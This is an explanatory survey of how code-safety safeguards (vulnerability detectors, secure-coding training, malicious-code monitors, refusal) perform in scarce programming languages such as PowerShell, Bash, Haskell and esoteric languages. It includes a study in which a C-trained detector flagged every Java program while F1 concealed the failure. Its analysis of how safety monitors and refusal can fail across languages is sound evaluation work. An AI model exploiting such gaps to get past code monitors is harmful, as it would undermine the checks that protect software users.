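# Code-safety monitors and secure-coding training in low-resource programming languages

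## Background: scarce programming languages and four safeguards for code

AI models now write, review and screen a good deal of the world's software. They learned to program from public code, most of which is in a handful of languages such as Python, Java, JavaScript and C. Plenty of working code is in other languages, such as PowerShell and Batch for administering Windows machines, Bash for similar jobs on Linux, the functional language Haskell, and the hardware languages engineers use to describe chips. Developers have built safeguards to keep AI-written code secure and to stop models from helping attackers, but they have trained and tested them mostly on Python, C and a few other common languages, so the safeguards may not work in less common ones.

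In *A Survey on LLM-based Code Generation*, Joel, Wu and Fard (2024) define a low-resource programming language as one with little material online, and therefore little in the data that models train on. They screened more than 27,000 papers and kept 111 on generating code in such languages or in domain-specific languages, which are built for a single field. For several of these languages, they found no standard benchmark. This neglect affects many people, since Rust alone has about 3.5 million developers. The survey focuses on whether generated code works and largely leaves out security. Its search terms include Rust, Kotlin, Haskell and Bash, but not PowerShell or Batch.

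The same language can also be classed as low-resource in one paper and high-resource in another. *Measuring The Impact Of Programming Language Distribution* (2023) ranks 14 languages by their share of one collection and calls the bottom seven low-resource, including C#, Rust and Haskell. *StarCoder* (2023), the technical report on an openly released code model, counts C# as high-resource, with 10.8 million files.

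### Four safeguards and one badly kept password

Suppose an administrator writes a script that backs up a server every night, and keeps the server's password in an ordinary text file next to it. Anyone who can open the file can read the password. *Password Plaintext Storage*, a page from the software-security nonprofit OWASP, points out that disguising the password with an encoding such as base64 does little to protect it. The script does what the administrator intended, but it contains a vulnerability, which is an unintended flaw that an attacker could exploit. By contrast, a script written to collect other people's saved passwords is intended for theft, even if it contains no vulnerabilities.

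A vulnerability detector takes in code and reports whether it is vulnerable, often with the type of weakness. It should flag the backup script. The types usually come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered list maintained by the nonprofit MITRE. MITRE's *CWE-256* is the entry for storing a password in plain text. GCVE's copy of the entry, *Plaintext Storage of a Password*, is marked "Not Language-Specific". The mistake is the same in Bash as in Java, though the code looks different.

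Some detectors are language models, and others are static analyzers, which check source code against written rules without running it. These rules can be very literal. For example, Microsoft's PowerShell analyzer, PSScriptAnalyzer, has a rule called *AvoidUsingPlainTextForPassword* with a short list of parameter names, including "Password" and "Passphrase". It warns when a script declares one of them as ordinary text instead of the protected type SecureString. Someone had to write this rule specifically for PowerShell, and it doesn't help Bash programmers.

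Secure-coding training fine-tunes the model that writes the code, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialized dataset. The dataset contains security examples, often insecure programs paired with repaired ones, and the resulting model should write fewer vulnerabilities. For example, when asked for a backup script, it should write one that fetches the password from a protected store. Researchers evaluate the training by testing programs the model writes. The most useful measure is the secure-and-correct rate, the share of programs that pass both functional and security tests, because a program that does nothing is usually secure.

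A malicious-code monitor also takes code as input, but it judges what the code is meant to do. It should allow a careless backup script and stop one that steals passwords. Research on malicious code does not necessarily cover security flaws. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Lightweight Yet Secure* that work on PowerShell malware looks almost exclusively for malicious payloads and rarely examines bad security habits in legitimate scripts.

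Refusal happens before there is any code to inspect. The model receives a request in ordinary language and either answers or declines. It should answer legitimate requests and decline harmful ones. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. It should be reported with the share of harmless requests the model declines, since a model that declined everything would have a refusal rate of 100%.

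### Scoring a detector

Detectors and monitors both sort items into two groups, so the same few numbers serve for both. Take an invented detector that examines 1,020 functions (named, self-contained pieces of a program), of which 30 are vulnerable:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Safe | 99 | 891 | 990 |

- Recall is the share of vulnerable items that the detector flags: 24/30, or 0.80.
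- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are vulnerable: 24/123, or about 0.20.
- The false positive rate is the share of safe items that the detector wrongly flags: 99/990, or 0.10.
- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right: (24 + 891)/1,020, or about 0.90.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or about 0.31.

The detector in this example is 90% accurate, yet four out of five of its warnings are false. A detector that flagged nothing would be 97% accurate. The example has one vulnerable function for every 33 safe ones, which is roughly the ratio that *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives for PrimeVul, a large dataset mined from 755 real projects.

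Many test sets instead hold equal numbers of vulnerable and safe items. On 30 of each, the same detector flags 24 vulnerable functions and 3 safe ones. Recall and the false positive rate do not change, but precision rises to 0.89 and F1 to 0.84. Nong and colleagues report that PrimeVul's creators argue against using accuracy and F1 as the main measures for this reason. The problem is worse in comparisons between languages. If the Python test set is balanced and the Rust one is not, F1 will be lower on Rust even when the detector is equally good at both.

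### Scarce code, scarce labels, scarce tools

A programming language can have little public code, few labelled security examples, or few tools for checking code written in it. These shortages often occur separately, although people tend to assume they go together.

Public code is the easiest to count, but the count depends heavily on the filter. Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) gathered 1.39 million PowerShell files from GitHub, the largest host of public code, for *The Stack*, a public collection of source code for training models. About 520,000 had a license permissive enough to keep, and 330,000 remained after near-duplicates were removed. *StarCoder* later reported 271,000 from the same collection. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) drew on a bigger archive and reported 680,000. Comparisons are therefore safest within a single source, and *StarCoder*'s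 table covers all the practical languages of interest. Some of its rows still need care. It lists 60,027 files in the hardware language VHDL but only 77 in Verilog, another hardware language, which is hard to believe. The likely cause is that the collection sorted files by extension, a method that also lost nearly all its files in the language D.

Esoteric languages, designed as puzzles or experiments, have far less public code than any of these. Brainfuck has eight commands. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks carry meaning, and a Shakespeare program reads as dialogue from a play. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) reports the number of GitHub projects with each language's topic tag: 684,596 for Python, 2,028 for Brainfuck, 125 for Whitespace, 86 for Befunge-98, 25 for Unlambda and 11 for Shakespeare. Tags undercount projects, and the figures count projects rather than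 files, so only the ratios mean much.

Labels are harder to come by, because each piece of code has to be shown to be vulnerable. *CVEfixes* (2021) uses the usual method, which starts from CVE records, the public catalogue of individual vulnerabilities in particular products (CWE, by contrast, lists types of vulnerability). A program downloads every record, discards those without a link to a fix, copies the affected project and saves the code from before and after the repair. The CWE type comes from the record. The first release covered 5,365 vulnerabilities in 1,754 open-source projects, and 973 of them came from the Linux kernel, which is mostly C. The method takes little manual work but mislabels some code, since a repair often touches functions that were never vulnerable and those get the label too. It also works only for open-source projects with a published record and a linked fix.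 Private maintenance scripts seldom meet any of these conditions, which is probably one reason why scripting languages yield so few labels.

The resulting datasets lean heavily towards C. Of the 93 that Nong and colleagues examined, 27 include C or C++, 20 Python and 15 Java; Rust appears in three or fewer. Forty-five cover only one language, and seven cover three or more. A few datasets nominally cover many languages. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) lists 27 for a later version of *CVEfixes* and more than 40 for CrossVul, but notes that the languages are not equally represented. *MVD* (2024) adapted the *CVEfixes* tools to build a multi-language detector and collected data for C and C++, Python, Java, C#, JavaScript and TypeScript, none of them low-resource languages. Even methods designed to need few labels have mostly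 been tested on C and C++, according to *When Labels Are Scarce* (2026), which warns that the conclusions may not carry over to scripting languages.

Lua, a small scripting language, has far fewer labelled security fixes than its share of code would suggest. *StarCoder*'s table lists about 27 times as many C and C++ files as Lua files. Reis and Abreu (2021), in *A ground-truth dataset of real security patches*, found 3,944 security fixes in C and C++ and five in Lua, a ratio of nearly 800 to one. The two counts come from different years and collections, but correcting for that could not plausibly close the gap between the ratios.

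Checking tools follow a third pattern. CodeQL, GitHub's analysis engine, turns a program into a database and runs queries on it to find known kinds of weakness. As of July 2026, GitHub's *Code scanning with CodeQL* lists Kotlin and Rust as supported languages, but not Bash, PowerShell, Batch or Haskell. It also warns that a scan of an unsupported language "may result in no alerts being generated", and a hurried user could take the lack of alerts to mean the code is safe. *Supported languages*, the equivalent page for the rival analyzer Semgrep, lists Bash as experimental and omits PowerShell, Batch and Haskell.

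The table compares these measures. The CVE column comes from *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* (2026), which assembled 200 known vulnerabilities to test automatic reproduction. The sample was not designed to represent languages, so the column is only a rough guide. A dash marks a missing count.

| Language | Files in *StarCoder* | Datasets, of 93 (Nong and colleagues) | CVEs, of 200 (*One Pipeline Does Not Fit All*) | CodeQL (GitHub) | Professional rules (Semgrep) |
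|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 12.96 million | 20 | 35 | yes | 710+ |
| C | 8.63 million | 27, with C++ | 11 | yes | 150+, with C++ |
| Kotlin | 2.24 million | – | 1 | yes | 60+ |
| Bash and other shells | 2.24 million | – | 1 | no | Bash experimental |
| Rust | 1.39 million | 3 or fewer | 6 | yes | 40+ |
| Haskell | 0.54 million | – | – | no | not listed |
| PowerShell | 0.27 million | – | – | no | not listed |
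| Batch | 0.25 million | – | – | no | not listed |
| Brainfuck | – | – | – | no | not listed |

Kotlin and shell scripts have almost the same amount of public code and equally few labels, but both commercial analyzers support Kotlin properly and neither does so for Bash. PowerShell also has few labels, despite a respectable stock of code and a dedicated Microsoft analyzer, PSScriptAnalyzer. The Stack has offered 520,000 PowerShell files since 2022, but the first benchmark of how securely models write PowerShell dates from January 2026, when Zhang and colleagues used PSScriptAnalyzer to label scripts. A good analyzer can therefore make up for missing labels, except for flaws that none of its rules describe. Haskell and Batch look poor on every measure with available figures, though either may have specialist checkers other than the two commercial analyzers.

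### Two meanings of "unseen language"

A language model is first pre-trained on a large amount of text and code, then given the narrower training that produces a safeguard. A programming language can be missing from either stage. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) calls languages absent from a model's pre-training "no-resource" and reserves "low-resource" for those like Lua, R and Racket that are present in small amounts. PowerShell is unseen in a much weaker sense. A detector fine-tuned only on C has had no security training in PowerShell, but its underlying model may well have been pre-trained on hundreds of thousands of PowerShell scripts.

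Zero-shot testing adds to the confusion. A zero-shot test gives the model no examples of the task and no further training for it, but the model may already have seen the programming language in its earlier training. For example, a model can be tested zero-shot in Python, the language that many models know best.

It is also very hard to prove that a language is entirely absent from a model's training data. Because outsiders cannot inspect the leading closed models' training data, Sharma and Chopra argue from public scarcity. They reason that Shakespeare, with only 11 tagged projects, cannot have made up much of any model's training data. This inference is sensible for Shakespeare but weaker for Brainfuck, which has thousands of projects.

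The distinction affects how to interpret a failure. Transfer means keeping an ability or a safeguard in a language that its training did not cover. If a detector trained on C does badly on Bash, a likely explanation is that the security training failed to transfer, since the underlying model has probably seen millions of shell scripts. Poor performance on Whitespace would be weaker evidence about the safeguard, because the model may be unable to read the program at all. Distinguishing these explanations requires separately measuring how well the same model handles ordinary, harmless code in that language.

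## How well models read and write scarce languages

A detector must understand what a script does to judge whether it is safe. Secure-coding training does little for a model whose programs don't run. Refusal depends least on knowing the programming language, because requests are written in ordinary language.

Most of the evidence on how well models handle a programming language comes from coding benchmarks, in which a model writes short programs and researchers run them against tests. The pass rate is the share of problems for which the model's program passes every test. It measures how well models write code, and researchers have paid much less attention to how well models read it.

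### Practical languages

*No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* tested four models on the same 227 hard problems in each of nine languages. The table gives pass rates for three of the models, in percent.

| Language | GitHub projects, July 2025 | o3-mini | GPT-4o | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 89 | 78 | 70 |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 86 | 59 | 65 |
| R | 981,000 | 80 | 55 | 40 |
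| Lua | 517,000 | 69 | 65 | 55 |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 84 | 54 | 27 |
| Julia | 81,000 | 73 | 52 | 45 |
| Racket | 22,200 | 52 | 32 | 28 |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| MoonBit | 400 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The drop in performance from Python to Haskell varies widely by model. OpenAI's o3-mini scored five points lower in Haskell, while Alibaba's Qwen 3 scored 43 points lower. A language's popularity also only loosely predicts how well models write it. R has nearly twice as many projects as Lua, but when four models were tested on three sets of problems, the pass rate was higher in Lua in 11 of the 12 comparisons, possibly because Lua looks more like Python.

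Gleam and MoonBit are so new that the models had probably seen almost no code in either, and about two-thirds or more of the failed programs broke the language's grammar. In the established scarce languages, the figure was typically below 10%, so the models had mostly learned those grammars. Further training on a modest amount of data (28 million tokens, or word fragments, of Gleam and 14 million of MoonBit), plus a step to restore the ability to follow instructions, raised pass rates on the hard problems in the new languages from about 1% to more than 25%.

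*Perish or Flourish?* (Lang, Lang and colleagues, 2026) tested three generations of OpenAI models on 721 programming-contest problems. GPT-5 solved 61% in Java, 58% in Scala, 52% in OCaml and 42% in Haskell. These scores probably understate GPT-5's ability, because the researchers switched off its reasoning. GPT-3.5 solved 22% in Java and 14% in Haskell, so both scores roughly tripled, but the gap between the two languages grew from 8 to 19 percentage points.

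About 24% of GPT-5's Haskell programs failed to compile, against 5% of its Java programs. This fits the finding that models mostly know Haskell's grammar, because the compiler also rejects grammatical programs with mismatched data types. *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (2026) found that models did about 5% better at repairing syntax and type errors in OCaml than at repairing logic errors or writing whole programs, and that they struggled most with abstract concepts.

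None of these three studies covers Bash, PowerShell or Batch. Benchmark builders have generally been slow to move beyond Python. LiveCodeBench, a popular benchmark that keeps adding new contest problems, was limited to Python until *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) extended it to other languages.

The newest models do much better on larger jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI introduced MultiLangBench, in which a model builds a version of the database program SQLite from scratch in 20 languages. OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* presents it as a measure of progress in languages such as COBOL, Fortran and Visual Basic. GPT-6 Astra passed an average of 87.4% of the tests, according to *OpenAI reports 87.4% MultiLangBench pass rate for GPT-6 Astra* (Daws, 2026). This score counts individual tests passed, so it isn't comparable with the pass rates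 above, and an average over 20 languages can hide a low score in one of them. Still, a model couldn't build much of a database engine in COBOL or Fortran without being able to write the language.

A language's popularity still seems to matter a little. In a 2026 test described in *What's the best programming language for coding agents?*, the blogger danluu had GPT-5.6 Sol write a complete decoder for the zstd compression format in many languages, working from the specification without internet access. Programs in more popular languages tended to be more correct and cost less to produce, but the correlation was only weak to moderate. Relatively obscure languages did badly, and danluu suspects this is because AI companies generate little training material for them. The test covered a single task, and danluu warns that closely related tasks can give quite different results.

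### Esoteric languages in a few attempts

EsoLang-Bench, published in March 2026, tests models on esoteric languages, the extreme case of scarcity. Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 problems, 20 at each of four difficulty levels, and asked models to solve them in five languages: Brainfuck, Whitespace, Shakespeare, Befunge-98 (whose programs run in several directions across a two-dimensional grid) and Unlambda (which builds everything out of a few basic functions). The easy problems include adding two numbers, and the hardest need classic algorithms, such as finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. A program received credit only if it passed all six of its tests.

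The five models were GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. Each received the language's documentation, and Sharma and Chopra tried five ways of prompting:

- The model answered once, with no examples.
- The model answered once, after seeing three solved examples.
- The model saw what happened when its program ran and could revise it, for up to five rounds.
- The same, except that a second model call commented on each failure.
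- The same, except that one call planned the solution, another wrote the code and a third criticized it.

The best score was 11.2% (nine of 80 problems), which GPT-5.4 achieved in Befunge-98 with the third method. The best scores in Brainfuck and Shakespeare were 6.2% and 2.5%. No model solved more than one problem in Unlambda or any in Whitespace. Every problem solved with a single answer came from the easiest level. The top models solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript, so the problems themselves were well within their ability.

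Neither examples nor repeated sampling helped much. Three solved examples raised the average by 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. With eight tries at each Befunge-98 problem, GPT-5.4 solved 8.8% of them, compared with 5% with a single try.

GPT-5.4's mistakes differed by language. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most of its programs were valid code, and the most common fault was doing the wrong thing. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70–100% of its attempts failed before they could run. Sharma and Chopra attribute this to scarcity, arguing that the model lacks even the grammar of the three scarcest languages. Their own counts don't quite fit this explanation, because Befunge-98 has fewer tagged projects on GitHub than Whitespace, yet models did best in Befunge-98 and solved nothing in Whitespace. These languages are also difficult by design, so a low score reflects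 both scarce training data and awkward notation.

### The same languages with tools

Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra tested coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run commands, on the same 80 problems (*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, 2026). They dropped Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. An agent worked through all 80 problems in a language in one session and kept its files between problems. It could run its own programs any number of times but had only three official submissions per problem. Each submission returned only the number of hidden tests passed, out of six.

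Both studies tested GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved. For March, it uses each model's best result from the five prompting methods.

| Model | Study | Brainfuck | Befunge-98 | Whitespace | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March, prompts | 6.2 | 11.2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | June, agent | 98.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | June, agent | 80.0 | 80.0 | 100 | 87.5 |
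| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | June, agent | 15.0 | 80.0 | 100 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | June, agent | 6.3 | 13.8 | 88.8 | 21.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | June, agent | 5.0 | 5.0 | 81.3 | 7.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | March, prompts | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | June, agent | 5.0 | 6.3 | 31.3 | 2.5 |

GPT-5.4 solved almost none of the problems in the March study and almost all of them in the June study, though the languages were just as scarce. The simplest explanation is that the March study measured what a model can write in a few attempts, while the June study measured what it can work out with a computer. Error messages can't explain the whole difference, since three of the March methods already included up to five rounds of them. The June agents also had unlimited test runs, files that carried over between problems, and the freedom to write programs in other languages.

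The strongest agents relied on that freedom in Brainfuck and Befunge-98, often writing a program in a familiar language, usually Python, to generate the esoteric program. When the researchers ruled this out for Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 problems solved to 29 and Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. GPT-5.4 still solved far more than the five it had solved in March, so the other tools and the longer session probably helped a good deal too.

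Weaker agents gained less from the same tools. Written advice describing the successful strategy barely helped them, and extra test runs left Haiku 4.5 near zero in Brainfuck and Befunge-98. With ready-made helper code, Sonnet 4.6 solved 64 Brainfuck problems instead of 12, but Haiku solved only 7 instead of 4. A good Python score is a poor guide to how well a model will handle a language it hardly knows. The six agents score within 7 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real bugs from Python projects, but their averages over the four esoteric languages run from 11% to nearly 100%.

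Sharma and colleagues don't claim that the languages were new to the models. Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (November 2026) also used a language the models may have seen before, the miniature assembly language of a puzzle game. Players of TIS-100 program a grid of twelve tiny processors and have competed on a public leaderboard for a decade. Wincon gave 16 models the game's manual, withheld the leaderboard and allowed 10 to 45 minutes per puzzle. On 18 of the 55 puzzles, the models found programs with a better trade-off between speed, size and processors used than any player had recorded, and three of these were outright speed records. Even if the models had seen TIS-100 code before, they can't have copied these results, because no player had recorded them.

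### From one language to another

All of this concerns general ability. Whether a skill learned by fine-tuning in one language carries over to others is a separate question, and the broadest study of it is by Baltaji, Pujar and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-lingual Transfer in Programming Languages*, which appeared in its final form in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. They took CodeT5, a small model pre-trained on eight languages, fine-tuned it for a task in one language (the source) and tested it on the same task in others (the targets). They repeated this for four tasks, with up to 21 sources and 41 targets per task. The tasks were:

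- Clone detection: deciding whether two programs do the same thing.
- Error detection: deciding whether a program will compile or load.
- Domain classification: naming the techniques that a program uses, such as sorting.
- Code repair: restoring a program that the researchers had damaged.

The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The repair score measures how closely the repaired program's text matches the correct program, so it doesn't show whether the repaired program runs. The other three are F1 scores.

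| Task | Trained on the same language | Trained on another language | No training for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Error detection | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Domain classification | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Code repair | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.28 |

Baltaji and colleagues stress that, on every task, training on another language beats no training. That is a weak baseline, because a small model that has never learned the task is more or less guessing. Comparing the first two columns is more useful, and shows that much of the skill transfers, with a loss that ranges from 0.04 in domain classification to 0.23 in code repair.

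Clone-detection scores depended on the target language. Averaged over all source languages, the score was 0.87 for Dart, which resembles Java and JavaScript, but 0.74 for shell scripts and 0.73 for COBOL. A well-chosen source language could make up part of the difference. Training on Perl gave 0.80 on Bash and, less predictably, training on Haskell gave 0.85 on COBOL.

Six source languages were common to all four tasks. Kotlin was the best of them on average, although CodeT5 had not been pre-trained on it, and JavaScript was the best for low-resource targets. C++ came last in both rankings. The differences were mostly small, but C++ and C dominate vulnerability datasets, so many security tools depend on them as source languages.

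To find out what makes a good pairing, Baltaji and colleagues trained a second model to predict the best source languages for each target, then measured which features its predictions relied on. The numbers of shared keywords and shared names, such as those of variables and functions, mattered most on average. Whether CodeT5's pre-training had included the languages mattered less, and a family tree of programming languages predicted good pairings poorly on its own. The ranking of features changed with the task, and it also changed when they gave a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, solved examples in one language and had it write code in another. In that test, the most important features were whether both languages state their data types explicitly and how many constants, such as numbers and pieces of text, their programs shared.

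None of these tasks concerns security, so the scores may not predict how well models detect vulnerabilities. Shared names help a model recognize that two programs both sort a list, but they help less in deciding whether a program is safe. A variable called "password" may look the same in Java and Bash, while the code that protects the password looks very different.

### Inability and restraint

A model's weak command of a programming language can make it both less safe and more safe. The model may miss a danger in a program it can't follow, but it may also be unable to write a harmful program that works, even if it doesn't refuse the request.

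The second effect can make a model look more restrained than it is. Suppose a hypothetical model receives 100 harmful requests for Python programs and 100 for programs in a scarce language. In Python it refuses 60 and answers 40, and 36 of the answers work. In the scarce language it refuses 30 and answers 70, but seven of the answers work. Researchers who count working harmful programs will find the model about five times safer in the scarce language. That count is correct, but it doesn't measure the safeguard, which refuses half as many requests as in Python.

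The difference matters because a model can get better at writing a scarce language while its safeguard stays the same. If the invented model learned to write the scarce language as well as it writes Python, it would produce 63 working harmful programs while declining as often as before. GPT-5.4 went from 6% to 99% in Brainfuck with better tools alone. Any comparison of refusals in Python and Bash should therefore report how often the model declined separately from how often its answers worked.

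A detector may also miss a flaw because it can't read the language well. Having the model predict what harmless scripts will print would show whether it can. If it can't, more security examples in C are unlikely to help. A model that reads a language badly may also flag whatever looks unfamiliar, which raises its false positive rate.

A model's ability to write correct code limits what secure-coding training can achieve. GPT-5 wrote correct Haskell for 42% of the problems set by Lang and colleagues, so its secure-and-correct rate on those problems could not exceed 42%. The share of correct programs that are also secure is a fairer measure for comparing languages.

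A safeguard may fail in a scarce language because its model doesn't know the language well enough. That explanation is weak when the model is a leading 2026 model with tools and the language is an established, practical one. It is much more plausible for a small model that reads each file once and gives a verdict, especially if the language is as new as Gleam or as strange as Whitespace.

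## Why a vulnerability detector trained on C raises false alarms in other languages

Most labelled vulnerabilities are in C and C++, so a team that needs a detector for another language may have to train it on C and hope that it still works. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested this in April 2026 in *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection*, fine-tuning two small open models on C and C++ and trying them on Java and Python. After the longest training, one model flagged every Java program in the test, safe or not, yet its F1 score was slightly higher than before training.

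Chen and colleagues attribute the false alarms to surface cues, which are names or syntax that correlate with a label in the training data but don't cause it. For example, if most flawed C samples call a certain copying function, a model may learn to flag that function everywhere, even in programs that use it safely. The experiments only partly support this explanation, because both models raised a great many false alarms before any training on C, and Chen and colleagues report no results on C itself.

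### Training on C, testing on Java

The training data came from the Juliet Test Suite, a collection of artificial programs that the US National Security Agency created to test static analyzers (*Juliet Test Suite v1.1 for C/C++ User Guide*, NSA Center for Assured Software). Chen and colleagues used version 1.3, which covers 118 CWE types (the official record is NIST's *Juliet Test Suite for C/C++*, 2017). *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026) counts 64,295 test cases in it, each with a flawed function and a repaired one in the same file.

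Function names in Juliet's files contain the CWE number and the word "bad", and comments mark the flaw and the fix. A model trained on the raw files could learn to rely on these labels instead of the code. Chen and colleagues therefore gave the functions neutral names, deleted all comments and removed the testing scaffolding. They kept only cases whose logic sits in a single file. Where a case split its logic between a wrapper and a worker function, they usually merged the two so that the sample made sense on its own.

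The small training set has about 3,100 samples, with the simplest version of each flaw, and the large one has about 70,700. The large set adds versions that wrap the same flaws in extra branches, loops and data transfers, so it contains much more repetition but little new information about what makes code unsafe.

The models were Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, each with about eight billion parameters. Fine-tuning trained a small set of added weights and left the original ones unchanged. The models had to answer yes or no and give a CWE number, without any reasoning. Only the yes or no was scored.

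For Java, Chen and colleagues used version 1.2 of the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small web programs, of which 1,415 are vulnerable and 1,325 are safe. The programs cover 11 CWE types, six of which also appear in Juliet's C and C++ code. Many of the safe programs are designed to look vulnerable. OWASP describes cases in which untrusted data arrives from the browser, but the program replaces it with fixed text before it reaches a dangerous operation. A detector has to trace the data to classify such a program as safe, so the false positive rate on this test is probably higher than it would be on ordinary safe code. In other ways the test is easy, since most of the programs are considerably simpler than real applications.

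### How F1 hid the false alarms

The table shows how Qwen3-8B did on Java source code. The last column is recall minus the false positive rate, which is how OWASP scores tools on this benchmark.

| Training on C and C++ | False positive rate | Recall | F1 | Recall minus false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.763 | 0.830 | 0.653 | 0.07 |
| 3,100 samples | 0.866 | 0.948 | 0.688 | 0.08 |
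| 70,700 samples, one pass | 0.955 | 0.960 | 0.673 | 0.00 |
| 70,700 samples, two passes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.681 | 0.00 |

The false positive rate climbed to its maximum while F1 barely moved. The reason is in the formula. F1 can also be written as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of flaws found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of flaws missed. Safe programs that the detector correctly passes don't appear in it anywhere. A detector that flags everything finds all 1,415 flaws, misses none and raises 1,325 false alarms:

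F1 = (2 × 1,415) / (2 × 1,415 + 1,325 + 0) = 2,830 / 4,155 = 0.681

The fully trained model has exactly this score. A team watching only F1 would have seen an improvement on the untrained model's 0.653 and might have released a detector that flags all code as vulnerable. According to OWASP, such a tool "adds no value", even though it finds every vulnerability.

A tool that flags everything or guesses at random scores 0 on OWASP's own measure. The untrained model scored only a little better than that. Training on the small set made it flag more of both the vulnerable and the safe programs, and it got hardly any better at telling them apart. Training on the large set removed the little ability it had to do so.

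On a real project, a larger share of the alarms are false because flaws are rare. In a hypothetical project with 100 vulnerable functions and 9,900 safe ones, the detector, at a false positive rate of 0.866, would raise about 8,573 false alarms and find about 95 real flaws. Reviewers would go through roughly 90 false alarms for each real flaw, compared with 99 safe functions for each flaw if they picked functions at random.

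### Feeding the detector syntax trees

To find out what set off the false alarms, Chen and colleagues changed the form of the code. A syntax tree represents a program as nested grammatical parts instead of text. In a simplified notation, the line `total = price * 2` becomes:

`(assign (name total) (multiply (name price) (number 2)))`

The same names appear, but in very different contexts. Chen and colleagues produced their trees with the analyzer Semgrep, whose raw output was 19.4 times as long as the source code. They reduced this to 4.0 times by removing bookkeeping data unrelated to the program's structure.

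In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues took the model trained on C text and gave it Java programs as trees, with no further training. If the model had learned to react to C-like text, the trees should disrupt that reaction and reduce false alarms. They also gave trees to the untrained model to measure the effect of the format alone, and trained models on trees to test whether trees are simply a better way to present code. Finally, they gave ordinary text to the tree-trained models to see whether the opposite mismatch has the same effect.

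| Training of Qwen3-8B | Java input | False positive rate | Recall | F1 | Recall minus false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Trees | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.681 | 0.00 |
| 3,100 samples as text | Trees | 0.583 | 0.723 | 0.637 | 0.14 |
| 3,100 samples as trees | Trees | 0.995 | 0.987 | 0.677 | −0.01 |
| 3,100 samples as trees | Text | 0.906 | 0.952 | 0.680 | 0.05 |
| 70,700 samples as trees | Trees | 0.970 | 0.981 | 0.679 | 0.01 |
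| 70,700 samples as trees | Text | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.681 | 0.00 |

Switching the text-trained model to trees cut its false positive rate from 0.866 to 0.583. This combination was the least bad detector by OWASP's measure, but it had the worst F1 of all the conditions, so anyone choosing by F1 would have rejected it.

The detector is still bad after the switch to trees, which mostly made it label code "vulnerable" less often. False alarms fell by 374, from 1,147 to 773, as 427 went away and 53 new ones appeared. The number of real flaws found also fell by about 319, from about 1,342 to 1,023. In the imaginary project, false alarms would fall from 8,573 to 5,772, but the detector would find only about 72 of the 100 flaws, and reviewers would still face about 80 false alarms for each real flaw detected.

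Chen and colleagues suggest issuing a warning only if the detector flags the code both as text and as a tree. On the Java test, this would leave 720 false alarms. Recall could be no higher than 0.723, because any flaw the detector misses in tree form would get no warning. They recommend this filter only where a false alarm is much worse than a missed flaw.

Giving the untrained model programs as trees didn't help, since it flagged 99.9% of the safe ones. Training on trees didn't help either. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the model memorized a new set of cues from the structure of the trees. A simpler possible explanation is that the tree-trained models kept the untrained model's tendency to flag safe programs in tree form.

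#### Llama and Python

Chen and colleagues repeated the small-scale experiments with Llama. Before training, it correctly passed only eight of the 1,325 safe Java programs, a false positive rate of 0.994. Training on C text lowered the rate slightly, to 0.983, and switching to trees lowered it to 0.905. After training on trees, Llama flagged every program in either format. Chen and colleagues describe this as a replication. It does replicate the effect of the switch, though the effect is much weaker. It can't replicate the rise in false alarms, because Llama's rate was already close to 1 before training. The evidence for that rise comes only from Qwen, with a single random seed.

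The Python test used the same text-trained Qwen model. Semgrep failed to convert 122 of the 1,230 programs into trees, so Chen and colleagues dropped them from every condition, leaving 420 vulnerable programs and 688 safe ones. Training on C raised the false positive rate from 0.703 to 0.858 and recall from 0.893 to 0.976. With trees, the false positive rate fell to 0.554 and recall to 0.698. By OWASP's measure, the untrained model did best, scoring 0.19. Training on C lowered the score to 0.12, and the trees raised it only to 0.14.

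### Which flaws set off the alarms

The averages conceal large differences between types of flaw. The table gives Qwen's false positive rates on Java for six of the 11 types.

| Type of flaw | Untrained, text | Trained on C text, text | Trained on C text, trees |
|---|---|---|---|
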